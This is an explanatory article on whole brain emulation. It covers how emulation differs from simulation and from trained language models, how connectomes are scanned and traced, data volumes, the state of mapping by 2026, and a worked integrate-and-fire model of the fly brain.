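# Whole brain emulation and the problem of understanding neural networks that nobody designed to be understood

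## What is whole brain emulation, and how does it differ from building an AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out which nerve cells connect to which and how each one responds to its inputs, and run the result as a program that behaves as the original brain would. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop at the University of Oxford in 2007. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Models built on a measured wiring diagram of a whole brain exist only for very small animals, and they are incomplete.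 Researchers have also run simulations on the scale of a human brain, but they estimated the wiring instead of mapping it, and Zanichelli and colleagues class these simulations as feasibility tests.

To build a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, developers start with a network of random numbers rather than measurements of a brain. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the network's output resembles human writing. Both this method and whole brain emulation produce a very large network whose inner organisation no person designed. The owners of such a network can inspect every part of it and still not know how it works.

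### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron, or nerve cell, sums the signals it receives from other cells and, if the total is high enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Neurons influence each other through contacts called synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a substance called a neurotransmitter into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and receptors on the other side respond by making the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, channels join the two cells directly and let ions pass, as the review *Gap junctions* describes. Not all neurons spike. In *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, researchers think that only a few neurons do and that many others pass on smoothly varying signals.

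Synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience, and learning depends on this plasticity. Besides point-to-point signals, the brain uses neuromodulation, chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of neurons respond. Even the worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules, many of which act as neuromodulators.

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses. How much work it takes to make one depends mainly on the number of neurons.

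| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | – |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | about 460 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 |

These figures are not equally reliable. Anatomists have identified every neuron in the worm. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* divides the 302 into 279 in the body, 20 in the pharynx and 3 with no synapses, and counts 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions among the 279. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses between them in the brain of one adult female fly. The human figure is much less certain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study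 of five elderly women points to between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. Even at the lowest of these estimates, a human brain has 200 million times as many neurons as the worm.

### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern computer run programs written for an old one by reproducing the old machine's low-level operations. It reproduces what the old machine's circuits did to the stored data, but not the currents in those circuits.

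Sandberg and Bostrom carried the idea over to brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopted their distinction. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it. An emulation matches the outputs because it runs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The 2008 roadmap also has a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its inputs. A rule f carries the state forward one step, and a second rule g turns the state into outputs O:

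x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The program has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. To count as an emulation, it must also have an F that is the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes a program whose internal workings are quite different and whose outputs match the brain's only because of how G produces them.

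The strict version is too strict for brains, because even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would do something the original might have done, though not exactly what it would have done on a given occasion. This makes testing harder, because a tester can compare the two step by step only for a limited time.

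Writers use "emulation" and "simulation" in different ways. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat emulation as a "mechanistic" kind of simulation. The Asterisk magazine article *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* uses "simulation" for a model that must react to a poke or a flash of light as the real worm would, which is closer to what Linssen and Koene call emulation.

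### The diary

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can become good at reproducing the writer's style and opinions. If somebody asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory from the physical trace that the experience left or report that there was none.

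The reason is that a diary contains little information about the very complicated system that produced it. Many brains, with different childhoods, could have written the same pages. Training rewards the model for matching the pages, and nothing in them favours one childhood over another, so more training on the same diary would not help. A developer could teach the model to decline such questions, which would stop it from inventing answers but would not supply the memory.

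The emulation half of this thought experiment assumes that the scan captured whatever physical change stores the memory, and that the running model uses it correctly. People also misremember, so a faithful emulation would sometimes invent a childhood scene, just as the writer would have. An outsider therefore could not tell from a single answer which kind of program had given it, and would need independent knowledge of the childhood or a look at how the program produced the answer.

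### How much detail does a copy need?

An emulation matches causes "at a chosen level", so whether a program counts as one depends on the level chosen. A program that reproduces every spike but ignores the chemistry in each cell is an emulation at the level of spikes but only a simulation at the level of molecules. The roadmap lists eleven levels, using a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop.

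| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of each cell |
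| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

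The simplest spiking models, at level 4, use point neurons. A point neuron has no shape, so it adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at one spot, and it fires when the sum passes a threshold. Level 5 usually means compartment models, which divide each cell into segments, each with its own voltage.

Going down the table, the computing power and data required rise steeply. The modeller needs to understand less, because a deep enough copy would rely on measurement instead of theory. A scientist writing a level 1 model of memory must already know how memory works. A level 10 model requires mechanics, which physicists know well, and the position of every molecule, which nobody can measure.

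Modellers can leave out individual molecules only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities. Lasers have it, so equations for the whole beam give accurate predictions without tracking each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation. They also cite the awkward finding that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. This shows that single neurons matter, but not whether single molecules do.

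An informal poll at the workshop put the required detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll covered only a small group of experts, and the 2025 report still lists the question of which biological details are necessary among the field's unsolved problems. Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, criticised its white paper in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published as *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He objected that the paper dealt almost entirely with acquiring structure and did not address how to identify the workings of an unknown system. He thought nobody could determine which level of detail is required without solving that problem.

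What counts as a whole brain emulation also depends on what the copy is for. The roadmap distinguishes an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of a species from one that resembles a particular individual more than any other and has most of that individual's memories and skills. It also lists an emulation that could hold down a human job, one that is conscious, and one that really continues the original person, but it mostly leaves these three aside as too poorly understood.

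### The minimal brain emulation

To say where simulation ends, Zanichelli and colleagues defined a "minimal brain emulation". Their table grades models on several scales, each running from pure simulation to great biological detail, and marks the required entries in bold. On the report's website Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, put the same requirements in words. The model must

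- cover approximately all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use point neurons or something more detailed, and
- run at the timescale of spikes.

In the report, "approximately all" means at least 90% of the neurons, while on the website it means 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The spiking requirement suits flies and mice better than a worm in which few neurons spike.

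A minimal emulation does not need plasticity or neuromodulation. The last row of the report's table includes both in full, along with neurons divided into compartments, but that row goes beyond the minimum. A model whose synapses stay frozen, so that it never learns, can still count as a minimal emulation. It would fall short of the roadmap's species-typical emulation, which requires the full capacity to learn. Meeting the minimum makes a model a candidate but does not guarantee that its predictions match the animal, which has to be measured separately.

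Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, uses a stricter standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, his introduction for lay readers. He calls an emulation "biologically faithful" if it has compartment neurons, growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, cells other than neurons, and a virtual body. He says no existing brain model fully meets this standard.

### Written, trained and copied systems

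A complex system can come about in at least three ways. One is for engineers to write it, as they do with ordinary software. Programmers include each instruction for a purpose, so even when the program is badly documented, a colleague can ask what a given part is for and expect there to be an answer.

Developers choose the number of units in a neural network and the general pattern of connections between them, but nobody decides what any particular connection strength, or weight, is for. The weights start out random. During training, the network makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, the training program compares it with the real text, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

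A whole brain emulation copies an organisation produced by evolution, growth and one animal's experience. The modeller takes the wiring from a scan and the behaviour of the neurons from recordings of living tissue. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping muscles, and brain emulation to an attempt to rebuild the bird. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likens AI to cut glass and emulations to diamonds grown in a laboratory. Both comparisons concern how closely a system resembles a brain, and neither addresses whether anyone could understand how it works.

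Schons has been inconsistent about whether a language model simulates a brain. He calls such models successful brain simulations in his guide, denies in his essay that they are brain simulators because their architecture differs from a brain's, and accepts the label "in a sense" in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Under the 2008 definition, the guide is right within limits, because a simulation needs only matching outputs. A language model therefore simulates a person only to the extent that its outputs match that person's.

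In practice, a brain model mixes the three origins. It contains equations that scientists wrote, wiring that they copied, and many values that nobody has measured. Even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable parameters, according to Schons. Where measurements are missing, modellers often use an automatic procedure to choose values that reproduce recorded activity, much as in training an AI. So part of a "copied" brain may be trained, and that part can match the recordings well even if it gets the causes of the activity wrong.

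### Access and understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom hold that someone could copy a brain without knowing how it works, and their plan depends on this. By their hypothesis, an emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. It does not need an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. If, to use their example, the brain binds the features of an object together through rhythmic activity across many neurons, a correct model of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if its builders did not know about it.

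In the symbols used earlier, access means having the complete state x and rule f in a form that a computer can run. The roadmap describes understanding as a compressed representation of the system's salient aspects in the experimenter's mind. Somebody with access can find out what the system will do by running it, whereas somebody who understands it can predict, at least roughly, what it will do in a kind of situation that nobody has run, and can say which change would alter its behavior.

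The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* aptly compares reading out a brain's connections and their strengths to knowing the weights of an artificial network. The developers of a language model have every weight on disk and can copy, pause, alter and rerun the network at will, but they don't get an explanation of what the weights do. Researchers use the word interpretability for the degree to which people can explain, predict and deliberately change what a system does from knowledge of its insides, and this can be low even when the system is fully open to inspection.

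Sandberg and Bostrom write that building an emulation still requires some functional understanding, because the builders have to recognise which data are relevant and know enough about normal brain activity to notice when the model goes wrong. They expected a working emulation to require a broad understanding of low-level processes, but far less than a full understanding of thought. A running emulation would also be useful for experiments that no one can do with a living brain. An experimenter could silence one neuron, rerun the same minute of activity, restore the neuron and silence the next, as often as needed.

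## How is a brain scanned down to its synapses?

An emulation needs a connectome, which requires images sharp enough to follow every nerve fibre and spot every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres because light waves spread. Electron microscopes can resolve details smaller than one nanometre, and nearly all existing connectomes come from them. In practice, researchers record the brain as voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side.

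### From brain to images

The procedure begins by killing the animal. Researchers flush its brain with a fixative, a chemical that preserves the structure of the cells, and then remove the brain. Tissue that dies before the fixative reaches it starts to break down, and careless removal can tear the brain, and later steps cannot repair either kind of damage.

Next, researchers stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal. The metal collects in the fatty membranes around cells and scatters electrons, so the cells' outlines stand out in the image. If a membrane takes up too little metal, two neighbouring neurons can look like one. Stains soak in slowly, which is one reason researchers first cut larger brains into slabs. Slabs about a millimetre thick have given reliable results.

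A slab is still far too thick for an electron microscope. In one family of methods, a machine cuts it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the microscope images each one. Sections can tear, fold or go missing, and a missing section interrupts every fibre that passed through it. In the other family, the microscope images the top surface of a block, then a diamond knife or ion beam removes a thin layer to expose the next surface for imaging. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives very fine detail in depth, but over long runs it leaves the surface uneven, and operators have to stop and flatten it.

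Even clean cuts lose a little tissue. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google Research said that small gaps remained where his team's software rejoined blocks of a male fly's brain. The team used a generative model, software that produces realistic images, to make the tissue look continuous. This makes the later steps easier, but the image at a seam is partly a guess, and a wrong guess could connect a fibre to the wrong continuation.

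Imaging is slow because the microscope must scan every voxel. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues put these machines' peak speed at 3.6 billion voxels a second, but only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included. At 200 million voxels a second, one machine would take 58 days to image a cubic millimetre at a resolution of 10 nanometres. A single advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of one female fruit fly's brain.

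### From images to a wiring diagram

Software then aligns the images so that each fibre lines up from one section to the next. Misalignment is a dominant cause of later mistakes. In the best cases, software has reduced it to 0.06% of image pairs. Even at that rate, an axon one millimetre long, imaged every 20 nanometres, would pass through 50,000 images and cross about 30 misaligned pairs.

The next task is to trace each neuron from image to image. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where researchers made the first worm connectome, bought a large computer for this in the early 1970s. According to Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student there, the staff took about two years to realise that it was nowhere near powerful enough. They instead printed the images as photographs and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers. Manual tracing still took 11.2 hours per neuron in early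 work on the fly. The adult fly brain is the size of a poppy seed but contains 149.2 metres of neural wiring, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*.

Today artificial neural networks do most of the tracing. One widely used type, the flood-filling network, starts from a single point inside a cell and works outwards, predicting which of the surrounding voxels belong to the same cell. It makes two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, so that a branch and all its synapses are no longer attributed to that neuron. A merge joins two neurons and gives each the connections of the other.

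Tracing has to be extremely accurate because errors accumulate along a fibre. If software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong between one image and the next, its chance of following a fibre correctly through 50,000 images is 0.9999^50,000, which is less than 1%.

People therefore have to proofread the result. They look at the traced neurons in three dimensions, compare suspicious places with the original images, and cut or join pieces. This step has delayed the zebrafish, mouse and human maps. Schons estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, whose branches are longer and more complicated. The fly estimate is close to the figure from the largest finished project. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account by the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work, puts the labour at 44 person-years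 for 166,700 neurons, or about 32 minutes each if a working year has 2,000 hours. The 40-hour figure for mice comes from one of the hardest cases, the local axon branches of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex, and simpler cells take less time.

Tracing a neuron shows its shape, but mapping its connections also requires locating its synapses. Programs search the images for the structures on the sending and receiving sides of each synapse and assign each pair to two neurons. Missed synapses weaken or delete connections in the map, and false ones add connections that the animal never had. Reported totals are hard to compare. International Business Times reports more than 300 million synaptic connections in the male fly, whereas *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives 125 million for the same project.

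Finally, software predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Electron micrographs do not identify molecules, so the software relies on differences in appearance. FlyWire, the project that mapped the female fly brain, assigned a dominant neurotransmitter to most of its neurons in this way. A mistake here matters more than a missed synapse, because if the software labels an inhibitory neuron as excitatory, every connection that neuron makes will have the wrong sign in a model.

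The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron for all these steps, at 2025 prices. Recent projects on small animals cost an estimated $100 per neuron. Mammals cost more, since proofreading one difficult mouse neuron takes $400 in wages even at $10 an hour, and Schons puts the usual price at about $1,000. Most newer methods aim to reduce proofreading labour.

### Tracing with less human help

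Google's PATHFINDER still uses electron microscope images but automates more of the proofreading. Ordinary tracing software examines a small region at a time, so it can join two fragments that fit where they touch but form an unrealistic neuron. PATHFINDER generates many possible ways to assemble the fragments. A second network, which processes a larger region and was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores each assembly on how realistic its branching and proportions are. A 2025 preprint reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

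If each of those hours is an hour of a proofreader's time, a cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours, or seven working years. At the earlier speed it would have taken more than 600 working years. The developers measured this gain on high-quality images from one type of microscope, and worse images could reduce it. A method that judges neurons by their shape is also ill-suited to detecting wrong joins that look natural. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has since improved both speed and accuracy by adding synthetic neurons to the training data. They still describe checking and annotating a fly brain as years of human work.

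Protein barcodes make it possible to trace a fibre without following it continuously. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 different proteins into brain cells, and each cell makes a random subset of them. Researchers stain the proteins in several rounds and read the combination as a label. Software can then use the labels to match the parts of a fibre on either side of a damaged section. In about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, this worked across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. Automatic tracing was also eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single-colour stain.

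Barcodes can be useful even when neurons share them. If every protein is simply present or absent, 18 proteins allow 2^18 combinations, or about 262,000, for the mouse's 70 million neurons. Twenty-five proteins would allow about 34 million, so in a human brain more than 2,000 neurons would share each one. Shared barcodes cause trouble mainly when the neurons lie close together. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million human neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to. Delivery is the more serious obstacle. Their example, an intravenous virus, reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells, and a neuron may not carry its proteins evenly to the far ends of its branches, where the barcode has to be read.

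### Replacing the electron microscope

Expansion microscopy enlarges the brain tissue instead of improving the microscope. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the cells' proteins from one another, and add water. As the gel swells, it pulls the tissue apart evenly in all directions. Details that were too close together for a light microscope to distinguish are then far enough apart to see.

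In 2025, a method called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) showed that light microscopy can be good enough to trace all the neurons in a piece of tissue. Its developers expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. After people proofread the traced neurons, accuracy was comparable to that of the best electron-microscope pipelines.

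At that speed, a cubic millimetre would take 270 days, nearly five times as long as on a 91-beam electron microscope, but LICONN used a standard, fairly inexpensive microscope. One faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, but its resolution of 250 nanometres is too coarse for dense tracing. Nobody has yet combined its speed with LICONN's resolution at scale. Uneven swelling in large pieces of tissue could also distort the fibres that the software has to follow.

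Another advantage of light microscopy is that researchers can attach coloured labels to chosen molecules. The LICONN team labelled proteins found at excitatory and inhibitory synapses, which let them tell the two kinds apart directly. They also labelled a protein in the gap junctions between astrocytes, which are support cells rather than neurons. The electrical junctions between neurons would need separate labels.

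X-rays could reduce the amount of slicing, since they pass through several millimetres of tissue. In 2023, researchers used them to make out individual synapses at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but they had to keep the sample extremely cold and embed it in a resin that withstands radiation. Imaging large volumes in this way is still in development. A consortium called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays and has reached a cubic millimetre a minute at a resolution of 300 nanometres. This covers volume much faster than electron microscopy, mostly because the resolution is coarser. A cubic millimetre holds only 37 billion voxels of that size, so the X-ray machines record about 600 million voxels a second, three times the sustained rate of one electron microscope. The resulting map would show cells and long-range fibres but not synapses.

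### How much data is a brain?

A millimetre is a million nanometres, so a line one millimetre long contains 100,000 voxels of 10 nanometres. A cubic millimetre contains 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000, or 10^15, voxels. At two bytes per voxel, they take up two petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

| Volume | Cubic millimetres | Voxels at 10 nm | Raw data at 2 bytes per voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
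| Cubic millimetre | 1 | 10^15 | 2 petabytes |
| Mouse brain | about 500 | 5 × 10^17 | 1 exabyte (1,000 petabytes) |
| Human brain | about 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 million petabytes) |

The largest scan of human brain tissue covers 1.05 cubic millimetres and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A scan of a whole human brain would take up about 15% of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at around 16 zettabytes.

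The total amount of data depends heavily on voxel size. Doubling the voxels' side length to 20 nanometres cuts the data to an eighth but blurs the thinnest fibres. Compression saves more space, and one method has shrunk electron-microscope data by a factor of up to 128 without harming the later tracing. At that ratio, a human scan would fit into about 19 exabytes. The finished wiring diagram is far smaller than the images, but researchers will probably want to keep the images of the first whole brains, because nobody knows yet which details a model will need.

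### What researchers have mapped by late 2026

The fly figures below come from FlyWire, MRC LMB, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* and Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. The worm, mouse and human figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | About ten complete maps, covering both sexes and several ages |
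| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,016 | Complete in 2023 |
| Adult female fly, brain (FlyWire) | 139,255 | Complete in 2024 |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord (BANC) | about 160,000 | Complete, published in June 2026 |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete, published in September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | at least 70,000 | Imaged and traced, proofreading unfinished |
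| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (MICrONS) | about 120,000 | Traced, about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 cells | Traced, 104 cells proofread in the original release |

The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and controls its legs and wings. Earlier teams mapped brains and cords from different animals, which cut the fibres running through the neck. About 1,300 neurons carry signals down from the brain and about 1,800 carry them up, and researchers could match only a minority of these across the cut. BANC (brain and nerve cord) follows them without a break, so a modeller can now trace a route from a fly's eye to its leg within one animal. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, presents a male map that also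 keeps these connections intact and is the largest complete connectome by number of neurons.

No vertebrate brain has a finished, fully proofread map, but the larval zebrafish is closest. Januszewski and Jain announced a forthcoming dataset, made with Harvard, that covers the structure and molecular types of neurons across the whole brain. Google has also released a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire, which combines the wiring of one larva's brain with recordings of its activity. Modellers particularly want both from the same animal, because they can then check a model built from the wiring against the recorded activity. The researchers next want to map an adult *Danionella*, a small fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

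The mouse and human samples are much less complete than their neuron counts suggest. Software has found 523 million synapses in the mouse cubic millimetre, but it assigned most of them to neurons that nobody has fully checked. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, contains about 150 million detected synapses and makes up less than a millionth of a brain. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. Many fibres in both samples also leave the block, so proofreading cannot show where they end. Current projects aim to cover 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2% of the whole.

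Most of these maps also describe a single animal. Two adult flies of the same sex would differ in their wiring too, and one map can't show which connections all flies share. Bock's $19 million project should help with such comparisons. The Transmitter reports that he plans to make smaller comparative scans for researchers without access to the equipment, rather than map another record-sized brain.

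### Why not scan a living brain?

Every method that resolves synapses across a volume of brain destroys living tissue. Fixatives stop the cells' chemistry, heavy metals stain the tissue, and knives or ion beams remove it layer by layer. Expansion microscopy breaks the links between proteins. X-ray imaging can leave a sample intact for a second scan, but the sample is already dead and full of resin.

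A scanner for living brains could not use any of this. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes that can distinguish single cells in a living mouse reach only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Functional MRI covers the whole human brain, but each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. X-rays penetrate deeply enough, but the dose needed to see synapses can damage even frozen, resin-filled samples and would be lethal to a living brain.

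Speed is another obstacle to scanning a living brain. A 91-beam microscope takes 58 days to image one cubic millimetre. A fixed sample stays still for that long, but a living brain moves with every heartbeat and breath, and a shift of one micrometre is 100 voxels. Its synapses can also change within minutes, so the first and last parts of a slow scan would record different states of the brain. A living scan would therefore have to be enormously faster than existing methods, as well as harmless. No known technique comes close, although these obstacles do not prove that such a scan is impossible.

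### What a scan leaves out

Even a perfect electron-microscope map would not contain everything a running model needs. It shows which neurons contact each other, at how many synapses, and how large those synapses are, but not how strongly a spike in one neuron affects the next. That depends partly on the receptors on the receiving side, and different receptor proteins look alike in the images. The same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another if their receptors differ, so even correctly predicting the transmitter does not always reveal whether a connection excites or inhibits. The map also omits most of the information about ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that determine how easily it fires.

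Electrical synapses are hard to find because the gap between the two cells is only about 2 nanometres wide, a fraction of a voxel. A map that misses them will show two electrically coupled neurons as unconnected. Neuropeptides can spread through the tissue and act on cells that have no synapse with the sender, so a list of synapses cannot show which cells these molecules reach. Chemists have identified between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

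Expansion microscopy can supply some of the missing information. Researchers have used it to label more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain, but only in small samples and over many rounds of staining. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might require hundreds of molecular labels.

The rules by which synapses change are the hardest to obtain, because a scan records only one moment. It also destroys the brain, so nobody can scan the same animal before and after it learns something. A static map can still help when researchers already know something about the learning from other experiments. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish, led by Columbia University, that combined the wiring of part of the hindbrain with other information to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. They call the result the most complete mechanistic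 model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one specialised circuit, and researchers could not have built it from the wiring alone.

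## How does a wiring diagram become a running model?

To turn a connectome into a running model, a modeller writes an equation for how each neuron's voltage changes, converts synapse counts into connection strengths, and has a computer update all the neurons in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. The equations contain values that no scan supplies, such as how easily a cell fires and how strongly one synapse affects its target. Modellers can assume these values, set them by training the model to perform a task, or take more measurements from the animal.

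### The integrate-and-fire equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron whose voltage drifts back towards a resting value between inputs. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied it to a whole fly brain with two equations per neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is its resting value, −52 millivolts (mV). The term v − V_rest is the leak, which pulls the voltage back harder the further it is from rest. The variable g is the input acting on the neuron at that moment, also in mV. If g stayed constant, the voltage would settle at V_rest + g. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly an input fades.

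When a neuron spikes, the g of each neuron it connects to jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

w = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 mV

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. A neuron spikes when its voltage rises above −45 mV. The program then resets the neuron's voltage to −52 mV and its g to zero, and input has no effect on it for the next 2.2 milliseconds.

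Suppose that a sensory neuron makes 100 synapses onto an intermediate neuron, which makes 170 synapses onto a motor neuron. The synapse counts are invented, and the other values are those of Shiu and colleagues. One sensory spike adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV to the intermediate neuron's g. The voltage rises much less than that, because the input fades faster than the voltage can follow. For one spike arriving at a resting neuron, with t in milliseconds, the equations give

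v − V_rest = (w/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage change peaks after 9.2 milliseconds at about 0.157 × w, or 4.3 mV in this case. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one sensory spike is not enough to make the neuron fire.

If the sensory neuron fires 100 times a second, its second spike takes effect 10 milliseconds after the first, when the intermediate neuron's voltage is still 4.3 mV above rest. The two effects add up, and the intermediate neuron fires about 3 milliseconds later. Its spike adds 170 × 0.275 = 46.75 mV to the motor neuron's g, which raises the motor neuron's voltage by up to 7.4 mV, so it fires too, about 23 milliseconds after the first sensory spike. The intermediate neuron's voltage resets each time it fires, so it needs two more sensory spikes to fire again. As a result, it and the motor neuron each fire 50 times a second.

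If the sensory neuron fired at a steady 40 spikes a second instead, the leak would remove too much voltage between spikes for the intermediate neuron ever to fire. The intermediate neuron would also not fire if an inhibitory neuron with 60 synapses fired in step with the sensory neuron, since the net effect would equal that of 40 excitatory synapses. By the same arithmetic, a connection needs about 162 synapses for a single spike to make a resting target neuron fire. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026), which reuses these constants, also gives a figure of roughly 160.

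### Assuming what nobody measured

Shiu and colleagues took the wiring and synapse counts of 127,400 neurons from an early version of the FlyWire map. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, they used software that predicts its transmitter, and treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and everything else as excitatory. They took the electrical constants from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons, and gave every neuron the same values, whatever its size, shape or type. No neuron in the model fires until the experimenter stimulates one or more of them.

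The researchers adjusted only one value, the 0.275 mV per synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Because they tuned the model to produce this response, only its other predictions test it independently. The response also depends on the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with all the runs on the real map.

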